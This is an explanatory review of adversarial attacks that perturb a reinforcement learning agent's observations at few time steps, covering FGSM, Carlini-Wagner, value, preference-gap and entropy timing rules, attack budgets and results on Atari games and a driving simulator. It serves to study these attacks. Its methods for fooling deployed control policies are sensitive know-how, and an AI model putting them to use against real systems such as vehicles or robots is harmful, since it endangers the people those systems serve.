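# Attacking a reinforcement learning agent at only a few time steps

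## How an agent's observations are attacked, and what the attack budget counts

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by rewarding it for the results of its actions. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a simulated road. At each time step it receives an observation, takes an action and collects a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. One complete run, such as a single game, is called an episode. Since 2017 researchers have shown that an adversary can make a well-trained agent fail by slightly altering its observations, without changing the agent or the environment. The simplest attack alters every observation. Other attacks alter only a few, and their success depends heavily on which ones.

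### Return, value and advantage in a game of Pong

Many of the experiments use the Atari game Pong. The agent moves one paddle up and down, the game's built-in opponent moves the other, and whoever lets the ball past loses the point. The first side to reach 21 points wins. The reward is +1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost and 0 at every other step. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, checked the game's six actions by hand and found only three different effects: up, down and nothing.

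The agent's policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action, which in deep reinforcement learning is a neural network. The training algorithm A3C produces a network that outputs a probability for each action. DQN (deep Q-network) produces one that outputs a score for each action, and the agent takes the highest-scoring action.

Those scores are Q-values. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, give the standard definitions, which start from the return, the sum of rewards from step t onwards:

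$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here r is the reward at a step, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and then follows its policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's usual choice. Researchers mostly report results as the undiscounted score, which in Pong runs from −21 to +21.

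When the ball is at the far side of the screen, up and down have nearly the same Q-value because the paddle has time to recover. A step is critical when the ball is about to reach the paddle, because the wrong action then loses the point and has a strongly negative advantage.

The advantage also gives an exact account of what an attack costs the agent. If ã is the action the agent takes while under attack, the change in expected return is

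$$J_{\text{attacked}} - J_{\text{clean}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t A(s_t, \tilde a_t)\right]$$

At the steps the adversary does not attack, the agent follows its normal policy, whose average advantage is zero by definition, so the total loss is a sum over the attacked steps alone. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version of this identity, with a safety cost in place of the reward, to bound the damage from an attack on only the first K steps. A large loss can come from many small contributions or a few large ones. In Pong, the few steps before each contact with the ball probably contribute most of the loss.

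### Perturbing one observation

The victim is the trained agent under attack, and its policy stays fixed. The adversary adds a perturbation δ to an observation x, small enough that a person would hardly notice it, and the victim's network computes its action from x + δ.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a very cheap way to find δ for image classifiers, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

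$$\delta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

J is the loss of a network with weights θ on input x with label y. Its gradient shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker raises the loss. FGSM uses a single gradient computation to move every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and his co-authors attributed its success to networks behaving almost linearly. In a linear function of n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m, the perturbation shifts the output by εmn, which grows with n even though each pixel changes by at most ε. Atari agents commonly take four images of 84 × 84 pixels as input, or 28,224 numbers on a scale from 0 to 1. With ε at 0.001, the shift would be about 28m.

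Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied the method to agents. A game frame has no correct label, so they used the victim's own top-rated action as y, assuming that a trained policy plays well. Raising the loss then pushes the network away from that action. DQN always picks the action with the highest Q-value, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Huang's team therefore converted the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax when computing the perturbation.

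FGSM leaves open which wrong action the victim will take. A targeted method lets the adversary name it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat the search for δ as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_p + c\, f(x+\delta) \quad \text{with } x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second is a penalty that reaches zero once the network picks the target t. In Carlini and Wagner's preferred form, f is the highest raw score among all other outputs minus the score of t, or zero if that difference is negative. The constant c balances the two terms, and the best c is usually the smallest one for which the attack still works. The method finds smaller perturbations than FGSM but takes much more computation. In their evaluation, Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each of 20 trial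 values of c.

Both methods need gradients, so they require white-box access, meaning the adversary has the victim's network and its weights. Black-box access covers anything less, and it varies widely. In the black-box tests by Huang's team, the adversary has no access to the victim's network but can use the training environment. It trains its own agent there, computes perturbations against that agent and applies them to the victim. This often worked, though less well the less the adversary knew. *Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) lets the adversary submit inputs to the victim and see the action probabilities. A genetic algorithm then searches for pixel changes that make another action more probable than the one the victim originally preferred.

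### The uniform attack

Huang's team perturbed the observation at every step of the episode, and computed each perturbation from scratch.

 

*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) named this the uniform attack, and work on attack timing has used it as the baseline since. Huang and colleagues tested it on agents trained with three algorithms to play four Atari games. In many cases an ε of 0.001 cut the victim's return by half or more, and agents trained with DQN were affected most.

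A change of 0.001 is smaller than one brightness level (about 0.004) in an ordinary 8-bit image, so rounding to 8 bits would erase it. An adversary therefore needs to change the network's input values directly, which requires much more access than holding something up in front of a camera.

### The timing problem

Lin's team also wrote down what it would mean to choose the steps well. For an episode of L steps, a variable b_t equals 1 if the adversary perturbs step t and 0 if it does not. The adversary then solves

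$$\min_{b_1,\dots,b_L,\;\delta_1,\dots,\delta_L} R_1(\bar s_1,\dots,\bar s_L)$$

$$\text{with } \bar s_t = s_t + b_t\delta_t, \quad b_t \in \{0,1\}, \quad \sum_t b_t \le \Gamma$$

R₁ is the victim's expected return from the first step. The attack budget, Γ, is the largest number of steps the adversary may perturb, and it is meant to be far smaller than L. The list of b's is the attack schedule.

At each step the attacker either perturbs the observation or leaves it alone, so an episode of L steps has 2^L possible attack schedules. In Kos and Song's Pong experiments, perturbing every tenth frame came to about 125 perturbations per episode, which puts L near 1,250. With L = 1,250, the number of schedules has 377 digits. Limiting the attack to 10 steps still leaves about 2.5 × 10²⁴ schedules.

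The adversary also cannot test schedules on a recording of one episode. Once a perturbation changes an action, the paddle ends up in a different place, and the agent no longer sees the later observations in the recording. The adversary therefore has to play out each schedule or predict its result.

Lin and colleagues therefore gave up on an exact solution and split the problem in two. They decided "when to attack", which fixes the b's, using a threshold on the victim's outputs. They decided "how to attack", which fixes the δ's, using Carlini and Wagner's method with the victim's least preferred action as the target. Their Pong example shows why timing matters. A perturbation at step 84, when the ball was close, changed the agent's action from "up" to "down" and made it miss, while one at step 25, when the ball was far away, had no effect on the reward.

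Choosing when to attack separately from how to perturb the observation makes the problem manageable, but the two choices are not really independent. Sometimes no perturbation within the size limit changes the agent's action at a critical step. A timing rule that does not account for this will waste part of the attack budget on such steps.

### Five things that papers call a budget

An adversary can limit other quantities besides the number of attacked steps, and "budget" does not always refer to that number.

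The most common alternative is to limit the size of each perturbation. For one version of their attack, Huang's team use "budget" for the total change allowed within a single image. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the Euclidean length of each perturbation but not the number of steps. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that shrinking an FGSM perturbation hides it better but weakens the attack. Two attacks with the same number of steps are therefore comparable only if their perturbations are similar in size.

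An adversary can also limit how many pixels or state variables it changes, without limiting how much each one changes. Qu's team changed only a single pixel, about 0.01% of the input, and still found significant losses in Breakout, another Atari game.

The amount of computation an attack needs is separate from the number of steps it perturbs, as an experiment by Kos and Song shows. Injecting an FGSM perturbation only at every tenth frame did little harm to a Pong agent. Computing a new perturbation at every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine frames in between did as much harm as the full attack. This second version needs only a tenth of the full attack's computation but still perturbs every frame.

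Computation time matters because the game keeps running while the attacker computes a perturbation. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used Atari games at 60 frames a second, which leaves about 16 milliseconds per frame. FGSM took 1.3 milliseconds against the paper's DQN agent in Pong. If each gradient step of an optimisation method takes about as long, a thousand steps would take more than a second, or about 80 frames. A perturbation prepared in advance took 0.027 milliseconds to apply.

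The fifth quantity is the number of queries to the victim, which matters most to an adversary without the network's weights. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists two attacks that estimate gradients through repeated queries and marks both as too slow. "Budget" also has rarer meanings, and in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) it is an average cost of deceiving the agent about how its environment works.

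### When one altered frame counts as four

Even the number of attacked steps can be ambiguous. A single image of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving, so designers usually give the network the last four images together. If the adversary alters one image as it arrives and the agent stores it, that image is part of the input at that step and the next three, so one alteration affects the input to four decisions.

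Whether a paper counts altered images or inputs that contain them can greatly change what its result means. An adversary who alters every fourth image has an attack rate (the share of an episode's steps that it perturbs) of 25% by the first count and 100% by the second, since every input contains an altered image.

If the adversary perturbs the whole stack at one step, as FGSM does when it treats the four images as one input, the attack counts as one step but alters four images. Three of those images are already in the agent's memory. Tekgul and colleagues object that the adversary would have to rewrite that memory, and that anyone able to do so could ruin the agent without any subtle perturbation. Lin and colleagues' formula adds δ_t to the state s_t, and their network's input was a stack of four images, so read literally, the formula describes this kind of attack.

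Some agents carry a running internal summary from step to step instead of using a fixed stack. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn a model of their environment, notes that altered observations corrupt this summary as well as the immediate action. The effect of one perturbation then has no fixed end, and the sum over attacked steps given earlier no longer holds, because the victim may still be acting on corrupted information after the adversary has stopped.

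### Measuring control over the victim

Researchers judge these attacks mainly by how far the victim's return falls and by how often the adversary steers the victim into a state chosen beforehand. To test steering, Lin's team picked target states by taking random actions for H steps from a saved point in the game, then restored that point and attacked. They counted a success when the final screen was close enough to the target screen. *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (2018) generalises steering by giving the adversary its own reward function, which can encode a target state or a less specific goal.

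An attack can succeed on only one of these two measures. The black-box attack in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (2019) lowered game scores no more than random noise did, but it could make an agent misbehave at a chosen later moment.

Totals can also mislead when an attack changes the length of the episode. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) points out that an attack that ends the episode early leaves less time for safety violations, so their total may fall even though the attack is more damaging. Attack rates can mislead for the same reason. Ten perturbations are 1% of a 1,000-step episode, but 10% if the victim crashes at step 100.

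Researchers usually show the value of good timing by plotting the victim's return against the attack rate. The curve runs from the return without any attack to the return under the uniform attack, at a rate of 100%. The key figure is the lowest rate at which the return falls to its level under the uniform attack. If perturbing a fifth of the steps is enough to lower a Pong agent's return from +21 to −21, perturbing the other four fifths does no further damage.

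However, a steep curve does not prove that the timing rule is effective. The score in Pong cannot go below −21, so if random timing at a rate of 50% already loses every point, its curve will also flatten early. The fair comparison is with another schedule, preferably random or evenly spaced steps, at the same rate and perturbation size.

### Reasons for attacking less often

Lin's team limit their attack to a few time steps mainly because an adversary who perturbs every observation is more likely to be noticed. Qu's team make a similar claim for attacks that are sparse in both pixels and frames. Kos and Song argue that an attack with fewer injections is easier to carry out.

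The third reason is limited access. *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017), which is about tampering during training, states that an adversary in a practical setting is unlikely to be able to perturb every observation. *ARB4WM* cites limits on computing power and other resources. Qu and colleagues imagine a medical system with a delay between taking a measurement and acting on it, which would give an adversary an occasional chance to attack.

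These reasons favour different attacks. An adversary worried about detection can watch the victim at every step and wait for the best moment, but one with only occasional access may not be able to watch every step or choose when to attack. Effort also depends on the timing rule. If the rule requires evaluating the victim's network at every step, the adversary makes fewer injections but still has to do that computation throughout.

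## 2017 to 2019: attacking when the agent's own outputs pass a threshold

Under the first timing rules, the adversary calculated a number from the victim's outputs at every step and perturbed the observation only if that number passed a threshold. Kos and Song used the victim's estimate of its own future reward. Lin and colleagues used the strength of its preference for one action over another, and Qu and colleagues used the entropy of its action probabilities, which is high when the probabilities are nearly equal. All three groups attacked fairly small networks that played Atari games, so their attack rates apply to the agents of that time.

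### Kos and Song's value threshold

Besides the action probabilities, an A3C network outputs an estimate of V(s). Training uses this estimate to determine whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The trained agent can play without it, but an adversary with the network's weights can still compute it.

Kos and Song perturbed a frame only when

$$V(s_t) > 1.4$$

They computed V on the unperturbed frame. They reasoned that an attack should disrupt the agent when it is close to a reward. A point in Pong is worth 1, so an estimate of 1.4 means the agent expects to come out more than one point ahead, even after discounting. In the undisturbed episode they plot, the estimate stays between about −0.5 and 2, so 1.4 is near the upper end. They do not explain why they chose exactly 1.4.

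To find out whether timing mattered, they compared this rule with their attack on every tenth frame. Both schedules used FGSM against the same A3C agent, which received Pong frames as 42 × 42 pixel greyscale images. The value threshold was far more effective, with about 120 injections per episode on average compared with 125 for the fixed interval.

This is good evidence that timing matters, because the two attacks differ in hardly anything else. But Kos and Song tested only one algorithm on one game, and they plot the results without stating average scores, so it is hard to say how large the difference was.

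The paper also reports the perturbation size ε inconsistently, as 0.001 in the text and 0.005 in the plot labels for the same experiments. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, only the larger perturbation would remain after rounding to 8 bits. The comparison between schedules probably holds either way, since all the plots have the same label.

The direction of the perturbation mattered a great deal at every size Kos and Song used. When they added random noise to every frame instead, noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected the agent. Only noise of 0.05 or more did severe damage.

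The attack on every tenth frame may have failed because it perturbed unimportant frames, or because the nine clean frames after each perturbed one gave the agent time to move the paddle back. The value estimate probably changes gradually as the ball crosses the screen, so the frames above 1.4 would tend to come in runs, and attacking them would make the agent choose several wrong moves in a row. Kos and Song did not test runs of the same length at random moments, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of high value from the effect of attacking consecutive frames.

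Later work suggests that consecutive errors matter a lot. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaced some of an A3C agent's actions in the Atari game Beamrider with random ones. A single random action had very little effect in most situations, but 16 in a row were usually enough to hurt the agent's performance.

Kos and Song's experiment with reusing each perturbation on the next nine frames supports the same conclusion. Reuse worked as well as the full attack, so a perturbation must stay effective for at least nine frames after the one it was made for, presumably because consecutive frames of Pong look so alike. The attack on every tenth frame therefore failed because it left the frames in between unperturbed, not because its perturbations were weak.

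### Lin and colleagues' preference gap

Lin and colleagues ignored the value estimate and looked at the action probabilities. For an A3C agent, the preference gap is the probability of the most preferred action minus that of the least preferred one:

$$c(s_t) = \max_a \pi(s_t, a) - \min_a \pi(s_t, a)$$

The adversary attacks at step t if the gap c(s_t) is at least the threshold β. The gap is 0 when all actions are equally probable and 1 when the agent is certain to take one of them. Lin's team reasoned that if a well-trained agent gives every action the same probability, the actions must be equally good, and that if it strongly prefers one action, failing to take that action would reduce its reward.

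Raising the threshold β reduces the number of attacks, but the adversary cannot know in advance how many steps of the next episode will pass it. The rule therefore does not enforce the attack budget Γ from the optimisation problem that Lin's team set out to approximate. An adversary limited to attacking 20 steps would have to find a suitable β by trial and error, and might still use all 20 before the most damaging moment.

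For a DQN agent, Lin's team used the softmax of the Q-values in place of the probabilities:

$$c(s_t) = \max_a \frac{e^{Q(s_t,a)/T}}{\sum_k e^{Q(s_t,a_k)/T}} - \min_a \frac{e^{Q(s_t,a)/T}}{\sum_k e^{Q(s_t,a_k)/T}}$$

The temperature T determines how sharply a difference in Q-values turns into a difference in probability. Lin's team set it to 1.

Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the preference gap is about 0.58. At a temperature of 10, the exponentials are 1.22, 1.11 and 1, the probabilities are 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, and the gap is about 0.07. With β at 0.5, the adversary attacks in the first case but not in the second, even though the Q-values are the same and a wrong action would lose just as much expected return.

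Raising the temperature from 1 to 10 has the same effect as dividing every Q-value by 10. Dividing all the rewards in a game by 10 also divides a perfectly trained agent's Q-values by 10, although the best way to play stays the same. The adversary's schedule then changes completely unless the adversary also adjusts β or T. A threshold that works against one DQN agent is therefore a poor guide to the right threshold for another.

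Real Q-values can be very close together. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) report in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that, for an agent playing Seaquest, one of the games Lin's team used, the average difference between the best and second-best Q-values was about 0.04, while the average value of a state was about 15. In a state with a difference of 0.04, a softmax at temperature 1 makes the best action only about 4% more probable than the second-best, so neither the best action's probability nor the preference gap can exceed 0.51. If β were 0.6, the adversary would never attack in such a state, however bad the worst action was.

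The softmax gap also depends on actions other than the best and worst. If the Q-values are 2, 2 and 0 instead of 2, 1 and 0, the worst action is still 2 below the best, but the gap at temperature 1 falls from 0.58 to 0.40. For a DQN agent, the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values would be a more direct measure. If the Q-values are accurate, this difference equals the return the agent loses by taking the worst action once and then playing normally.

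### Matching the uniform attack with a quarter of the steps

Lin and colleagues tested the rule on five Atari games: Pong, Ms. Pacman, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. For each game they attacked agents trained with A3C and agents trained with DQN. They stopped each search for a perturbation once every pixel was within 0.007 of its original value, a difference of less than two brightness levels in an 8-bit image.

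They varied β and plotted the agent's return against the resulting attack rate. On average, attacking about 25% of the steps in an episode was enough to match the uniform attack. The rate varies with the agent and the game. Sun, Zhang and colleagues reran the rule as a baseline in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and found that 9% was enough in Pong.

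Plotting the return against the attack rate was sensible because it makes agents comparable even when the same β produces very different rates for them. Such differences are likely when some agents have softmaxed Q-values and others have true probabilities. On this comparison, Lin's team found the DQN agents more vulnerable than the A3C agents in "most games except Pong". They suggest that stronger agents may be more robust, since A3C generally played Atari games better than DQN did.

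The plots have one curve for A3C and one for DQN in each game, but none for randomly timed attacks. They therefore show that three-quarters of the steps did not need to be perturbed, but not how much of that reduction came from using the preference gap to choose the steps. Perturbing a random quarter of the steps might also have been enough in some of the games. Kos and Song's failed attack on every tenth frame is a reason to doubt this for Pong, but a quarter of the steps is much more than a tenth, and randomly chosen steps are sometimes consecutive.

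### Qu and colleagues' entropy threshold

Both of these attacks use the victim's gradients. Qu and colleagues wanted to find out how much an adversary could do with only the victim's action probabilities, while changing only a few pixels in a few frames. Their adversary chooses frames by their normalised entropy:

$$\zeta_t = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} p(a_i)\log p(a_i)}{\log m}$$

Here m is the number of actions and p(a_i) is the probability of action i. The entropy ζ_t is 1 when all actions are equally probable and approaches 0 as one action becomes certain. The adversary attacks when ζ_t is below a threshold ζ*, because low entropy means the agent is confident. On Pong, the ball was close to the paddle in frames with low entropy and far away in frames with entropy near 1. Lin's team had found a similar pattern with the preference gap.

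Once the adversary has picked a frame, its genetic algorithm starts with random pixel changes, keeps the best ones, and combines and mutates them to produce new ones. The algorithm scores each candidate perturbation δ by

$$D = \max_{j \neq o} \pi(a_j \mid s_t + \delta) - \pi(a_o \mid s_t + \delta)$$

where a_o is the action that the victim originally preferred. If D is positive, some other action is now more probable than the original one, and a victim that always takes its most probable action will change its choice. The search stops as soon as this happens. Otherwise it gives up after 400 evaluations, and each evaluation is a query to the victim.

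Two differences from Lin's attack make the numbers hard to compare. Qu's search accepts any change of action, even a switch to the second-best one, so a successful perturbation may reduce the victim's reward very little. The adversary may also set its chosen pixels to any grey level from 0 to 255, which lets it turn a black pixel white, whereas Lin's attack changed many pixels by less than two levels each.

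Qu's team attacked agents playing Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Qbert and BeamRider. They took the agents from a public collection of policies trained with DQN, PPO2, A2C and ACKTR. The last three algorithms train a network to output action probabilities directly, while DQN was used with a softmax added to its output. The results include averages over 30 runs for each setting.

In one series of experiments they varied the number of pixels from 1 to 10 and set ζ* to the average entropy over all frames. In most games, changing four pixels or fewer was enough to fool the agents almost completely. However, a threshold at the average can easily leave a large share of the frames below it, so this series says more about how few pixels an attack needs than about how few steps. In another series they fixed the number of pixels at four and varied ζ*. The main results differ by game and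 algorithm:

| Game | Victims | Pixels changed per attacked frame | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | All four algorithms | 1 | Return fell by more than half, with ζ* at the average entropy |
| Breakout | PPO2, A2C, ACKTR | 4 | Return fell to 0 once ζ* was above 0.3 |
| Qbert | DQN | 2 | Return fell from 10,000 to 0, with ζ* at the average entropy |
| Qbert | All four algorithms | 4 | Return fell below 2,000 once ζ* was above 0.6; PPO2 had started at 14,000 |
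| Space Invaders | A2C and DQN | 1 to 10 | A2C scored higher without an attack, but its return fell faster as the number of pixels grew |
| Pong and Seaquest | PPO2 and DQN | 4 | PPO2 was more sensitive to a rising ζ*; DQN held up until ζ* was close to 1 |

The Space Invaders result counts against the suggestion by Lin and colleagues that stronger agents are more robust. There is little evidence on either side, and the two papers used different algorithms and attacks, so it is probably best not to assume that an agent's score is generally related to its resistance to attack.

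### Six frames of Breakout

The most striking result comes from Breakout, in which the agent moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Qu and colleagues changed a single pixel in each attacked frame and lowered the threshold so that few frames qualified. Attacking an average of six frames per game cut the DQN agent's return from 224 to 13.7, a loss of 94%. The games averaged 535 frames, so they attacked about 1% of them.

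This is far below the 25% that Lin's team reported, but Breakout was not among their games, and it has features that suit a sparse attack. A player has five lives and loses one whenever the paddle misses the ball, so six frames is little more than one perturbation per life. Losing lives faster also ends the game sooner, and Qu's team found that attacking fewer than 50 frames shortened Breakout games considerably. It is not clear whether the 535 frames are the length of an attacked game or a normal one. If they are the length of an attacked game, and normal games last longer, six frames would be an even smaller share of a normal game.

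The PPO2 agent also lost much of its return under the same setting, but the attack used 27 frames. The threshold determined how many frames the adversary attacked, regardless of the damage, and the same threshold selects different numbers of frames for different algorithms. The frame counts therefore don't show that DQN was over four times as vulnerable. The attack on PPO2 might have worked with fewer than 27 frames if the adversary had chosen a lower threshold.

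The scale of the Q-values probably explains part of this difference. With Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, the normalised entropy is 0.76 at a temperature of 1 and 0.997 at a temperature of 10. If an agent's Q-values are close together, almost every frame has an entropy near 1, and the adversary hardly attacks until ζ* is also near 1. This would explain why the DQN agents in Pong and Seaquest seemed to withstand the attack at most thresholds. Qu's team also attribute this apparent resistance to DQN's use of Q-values, which leads to far fewer attacked frames at a given threshold.

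Like Lin's team, Qu's team did not compare their schedule with attacks on random frames at the same rate. This omission matters less for the six-frame attack than for thresholds that select a large share of the frames, because six random frames out of 535 would usually miss the moments when the ball reaches the paddle.

The attack changes few frames and pixels but can require many queries. The adversary needs one query per frame to compute the entropy and up to 400 more for each frame it attacks. To reduce the number of queries, Qu's team started the search from the perturbation that had worked on the previous attacked frame. In tests on four random frames from each game, this generally made the search much faster. In some cases the old perturbation worked on the new frame without any further search, which is consistent with what Kos and Song found when they reused FGSM perturbations.

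Qu's "black-box" adversary still sees a probability for every action, whereas many deployed systems would reveal only the action they took. An adversary who sees a single action per frame cannot compute the entropy of the action probabilities, and the genetic algorithm would have no score to improve until the action changed.

### High value and high confidence are different things

The value threshold and the preference gap measure almost unrelated quantities. Each Q-value is the sum of the state's value and the action's advantage. Kos and Song use only the value, while the softmax version of the preference gap depends only on the advantages, because adding the same number to every Q-value leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. In the Seaquest example, raising V from 15 to 30 would not change the preference gap, and a value threshold would give the same result whether the wrong action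 loses 0.04 or 10.

Wang and colleagues built a network that estimates the value and the advantages separately. They examined which parts of the image affected each estimate in Enduro, an Atari racing game in which the player must avoid other cars. The value estimate depended on the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and on the score. The advantage estimates depended on the image mainly when a car was immediately in front. With an empty road ahead, steering left or right made practically no difference, although the agent could still expect plenty of reward.

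A high value estimate is a poor sign that a step is critical. In Pong, the value is high when the agent has just hit a shot that the opponent cannot reach, but nothing the agent does then will change the outcome of the point, so a perturbation is wasted. The value threshold can also miss critical steps. When a difficult ball is coming towards the agent, it may expect to lose the point, so its value estimate is low, yet one correct move could save it. The problem is worse in tasks where the main danger is a penalty. If a driving agent receives a large negative reward for crashing, its value estimate falls as a crash becomes likely, and the adversary stops attacking just when a wrong turn would be most harmful.

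The value threshold worked so well in Pong partly because the agent won nearly every point. Its value estimate was therefore high whenever it was about to win another, which probably included many of the moments when it was moving to hit the ball. The threshold also probably selected runs of consecutive frames, which helped. Neither of these has to be true in another game.

Confidence is closer to what the adversary needs. If a well-trained agent gives its actions equal probabilities, it is reasonable to expect that forcing one of them will not reduce its reward much. High confidence is weaker evidence that an attack will do much damage, since a policy can put nearly all of its probability on an action that is only slightly better than the alternatives. Action probabilities show which action the agent prefers, but they are not measured in units of reward.

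Sun and colleagues found an example of this in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The preference gap was large on straight sections, so the adversary tended to attack there. They explain that the agent could gain more reward on a straight and so had a strong preference about how to steer, even though a mistake there was not critical. The car was more vulnerable close to a corner, where it was less stable and a wrong movement could easily cause a collision.

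Researchers can also test directly whether an agent's outputs predict the damage from wrong actions. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the true criticality of a moment as the average loss of reward when random actions replace the agent's next n actions. Measuring it requires many simulated continuations of the game, so the paper compares it with a proxy that the agent can compute as it plays. True criticality should always rise with the proxy, but the relationship was often noisy. *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* found that for an A3C agent in Pong, with four random actions in a row, true criticality did not seem to rise consistently with the proxy. The agent averaged between 20 and 21 points out of a possible 21, so an agent can evidently play very well even when its outputs don't rank its critical moments correctly.

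These results do not apply directly to the preference gap, because the proxy reached values above 5 in Beamrider, which the preference gap cannot reach, and because random actions usually do less harm than the worst action. But the adversary has the same difficulty, since it also uses the agent's outputs to predict a loss it has not measured.

Confidence is also hard to measure when several actions have the same effect. Kos and Song found that Pong's six actions have only three different effects. Suppose the agent gives each of the two "up" actions a probability of 0.5. It is certain to move up, but the preference gap is only 0.5 and the normalised entropy is 0.39 instead of 0, so an adversary with β at 0.6 or ζ* at 0.3 would not attack.

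### Confident agents may be harder to fool

Another drawback of the preference gap is that, other things being equal, it leads the adversary to attack at the steps where its perturbations are most likely to fail. A tiny perturbation may be enough to reverse the order of two actions with nearly equal probabilities, but if one action has a probability of 0.99, the perturbation has to shift the network's outputs much further.

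*Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pan and Cambria, 2022) notes that some attacks use the opposite rule and perturb the agent only when the variance of its Q-values is low, to stay stealthy. At such steps the agent has little preference between actions, so a small perturbation should be enough to change its choice, but the wrong action will usually lose less reward too. Which rule is better depends on how large a perturbation the adversary can use. In the Atari experiments even very small perturbations usually changed the action, which favours attacking when the agent is confident. Against an agent trained to resist perturbations, the low-variance rule might be better.

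Li's team also object that someone has to set the threshold by hand and that the rules ignore the long-term effects of an attack. The preference gap describes a single decision and involves no prediction of later states, unlike the enchanting attack from the same paper by Lin and colleagues. This simplification is tolerable in Pong, because missing the ball gives the opponent a point almost immediately. But a car that turns slightly the wrong way may hit a barrier several steps later or may recover, and the adversary cannot tell which will happen from the agent's current action probabilities.

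Threshold rules also reduce computation by less than they reduce the number of attacks, because the adversary still has to evaluate the victim's network on every frame. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, describes timing methods of this kind as reducing the number of attacks computed to a fraction α of the episode's length, but for threshold rules this applies only to the perturbations. Evaluating the network on every frame adds little if each perturbation takes hundreds of gradient steps or queries, but with FGSM it is a substantial part of the total computation.

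### Why the preference gap fails for continuous actions

An Atari agent chooses from a short list of actions, but a robot or a car usually chooses from infinitely many numbers, such as steering angles between −1 and 1, so the preference gap does not carry over directly to this case.

Agents with continuous actions often choose them from a normal distribution, with the network supplying the mean. The policy then has a probability density instead of a list of probabilities. In the tails the density is practically zero, so the maximum minus the minimum is simply the height of the peak:

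$$\max_a \pi(s,a) - \min_a \pi(s,a) \approx \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

With a standard deviation σ of 0.1, this is about 4, so it is no longer a difference between two probabilities, which would lie between 0 and 1. It also depends on the units, because measuring the steering angle on a scale ten times larger makes the peak ten times lower. Some agents use the same σ in every state, which makes the "gap" the same at every step, so the adversary attacks either at every step or never.

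Other agents have no action probabilities to compare. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), for example, trains a network that outputs one exact action for each observation. Sun and colleagues used their own method to attack a DDPG agent in TORCS. To test the preference gap in the same simulator, they had to train a different agent with A3C and restrict it to seven steering positions, so their TORCS comparison is between attacks on two different agents.

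Entropy has a standard definition for continuous distributions. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), which is about helping people judge when to trust an agent, defines a critical state as one in which the policy strongly prefers a small set of actions. It uses low entropy to identify these states and notes that this works for both discrete and continuous actions. But the entropy of a normal distribution depends only on σ, so it is equally useless when σ never changes. Entropy also has no fixed range and can be negative, so a threshold between 0 and 1, like the one Qu and colleagues use, would have no clear meaning.

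The paper found entropy less reliable in practice than Q-values. It used soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards the agent for high entropy, and the agent could exploit this. For example, if the simulator reduces every steering command above 1 to 1, an agent turning as sharply as possible can spread its probability over a wide range of commands above 1. Its entropy is then high even though all those commands produce the same turn. Q-values avoid this problem because commands with the same effect have the same expected return.

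SAC and DDPG both train a separate network, called the critic, to estimate Q-values. An adversary with a copy of the critic could use it to compare the victim's chosen action with the worst one available, but would have to search a continuous range of actions to find the worst. The critic isn't needed to run the agent after training, and an adversary who obtains only the deployed policy would have to train their own critic.

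## 2017 to 2020: predicting or learning which steps do the most damage

An adversary that applies a threshold to the victim's outputs can judge how strongly the victim prefers its next action, but not what would follow from a wrong one. To estimate the consequences, it can build a model that predicts the next few states, or it can attack in many practice runs and learn which attacks work. The first researchers to use prediction cared more about steering an agent to a particular place than about perturbing few steps. By 2020 others had used prediction and learning to cut the number of perturbed steps to between one and five, though how small that is depends heavily on the total it is compared with.

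### The enchanting attack

Lin and colleagues introduced the enchanting attack in the same paper as their preference-gap rule. The adversary picks a target state and tries to bring the victim there in H steps. It first looks for a sequence of actions that leads to the target, assuming that it can make the victim take any action. It then perturbs the current observation so that the victim takes the first action in that sequence.

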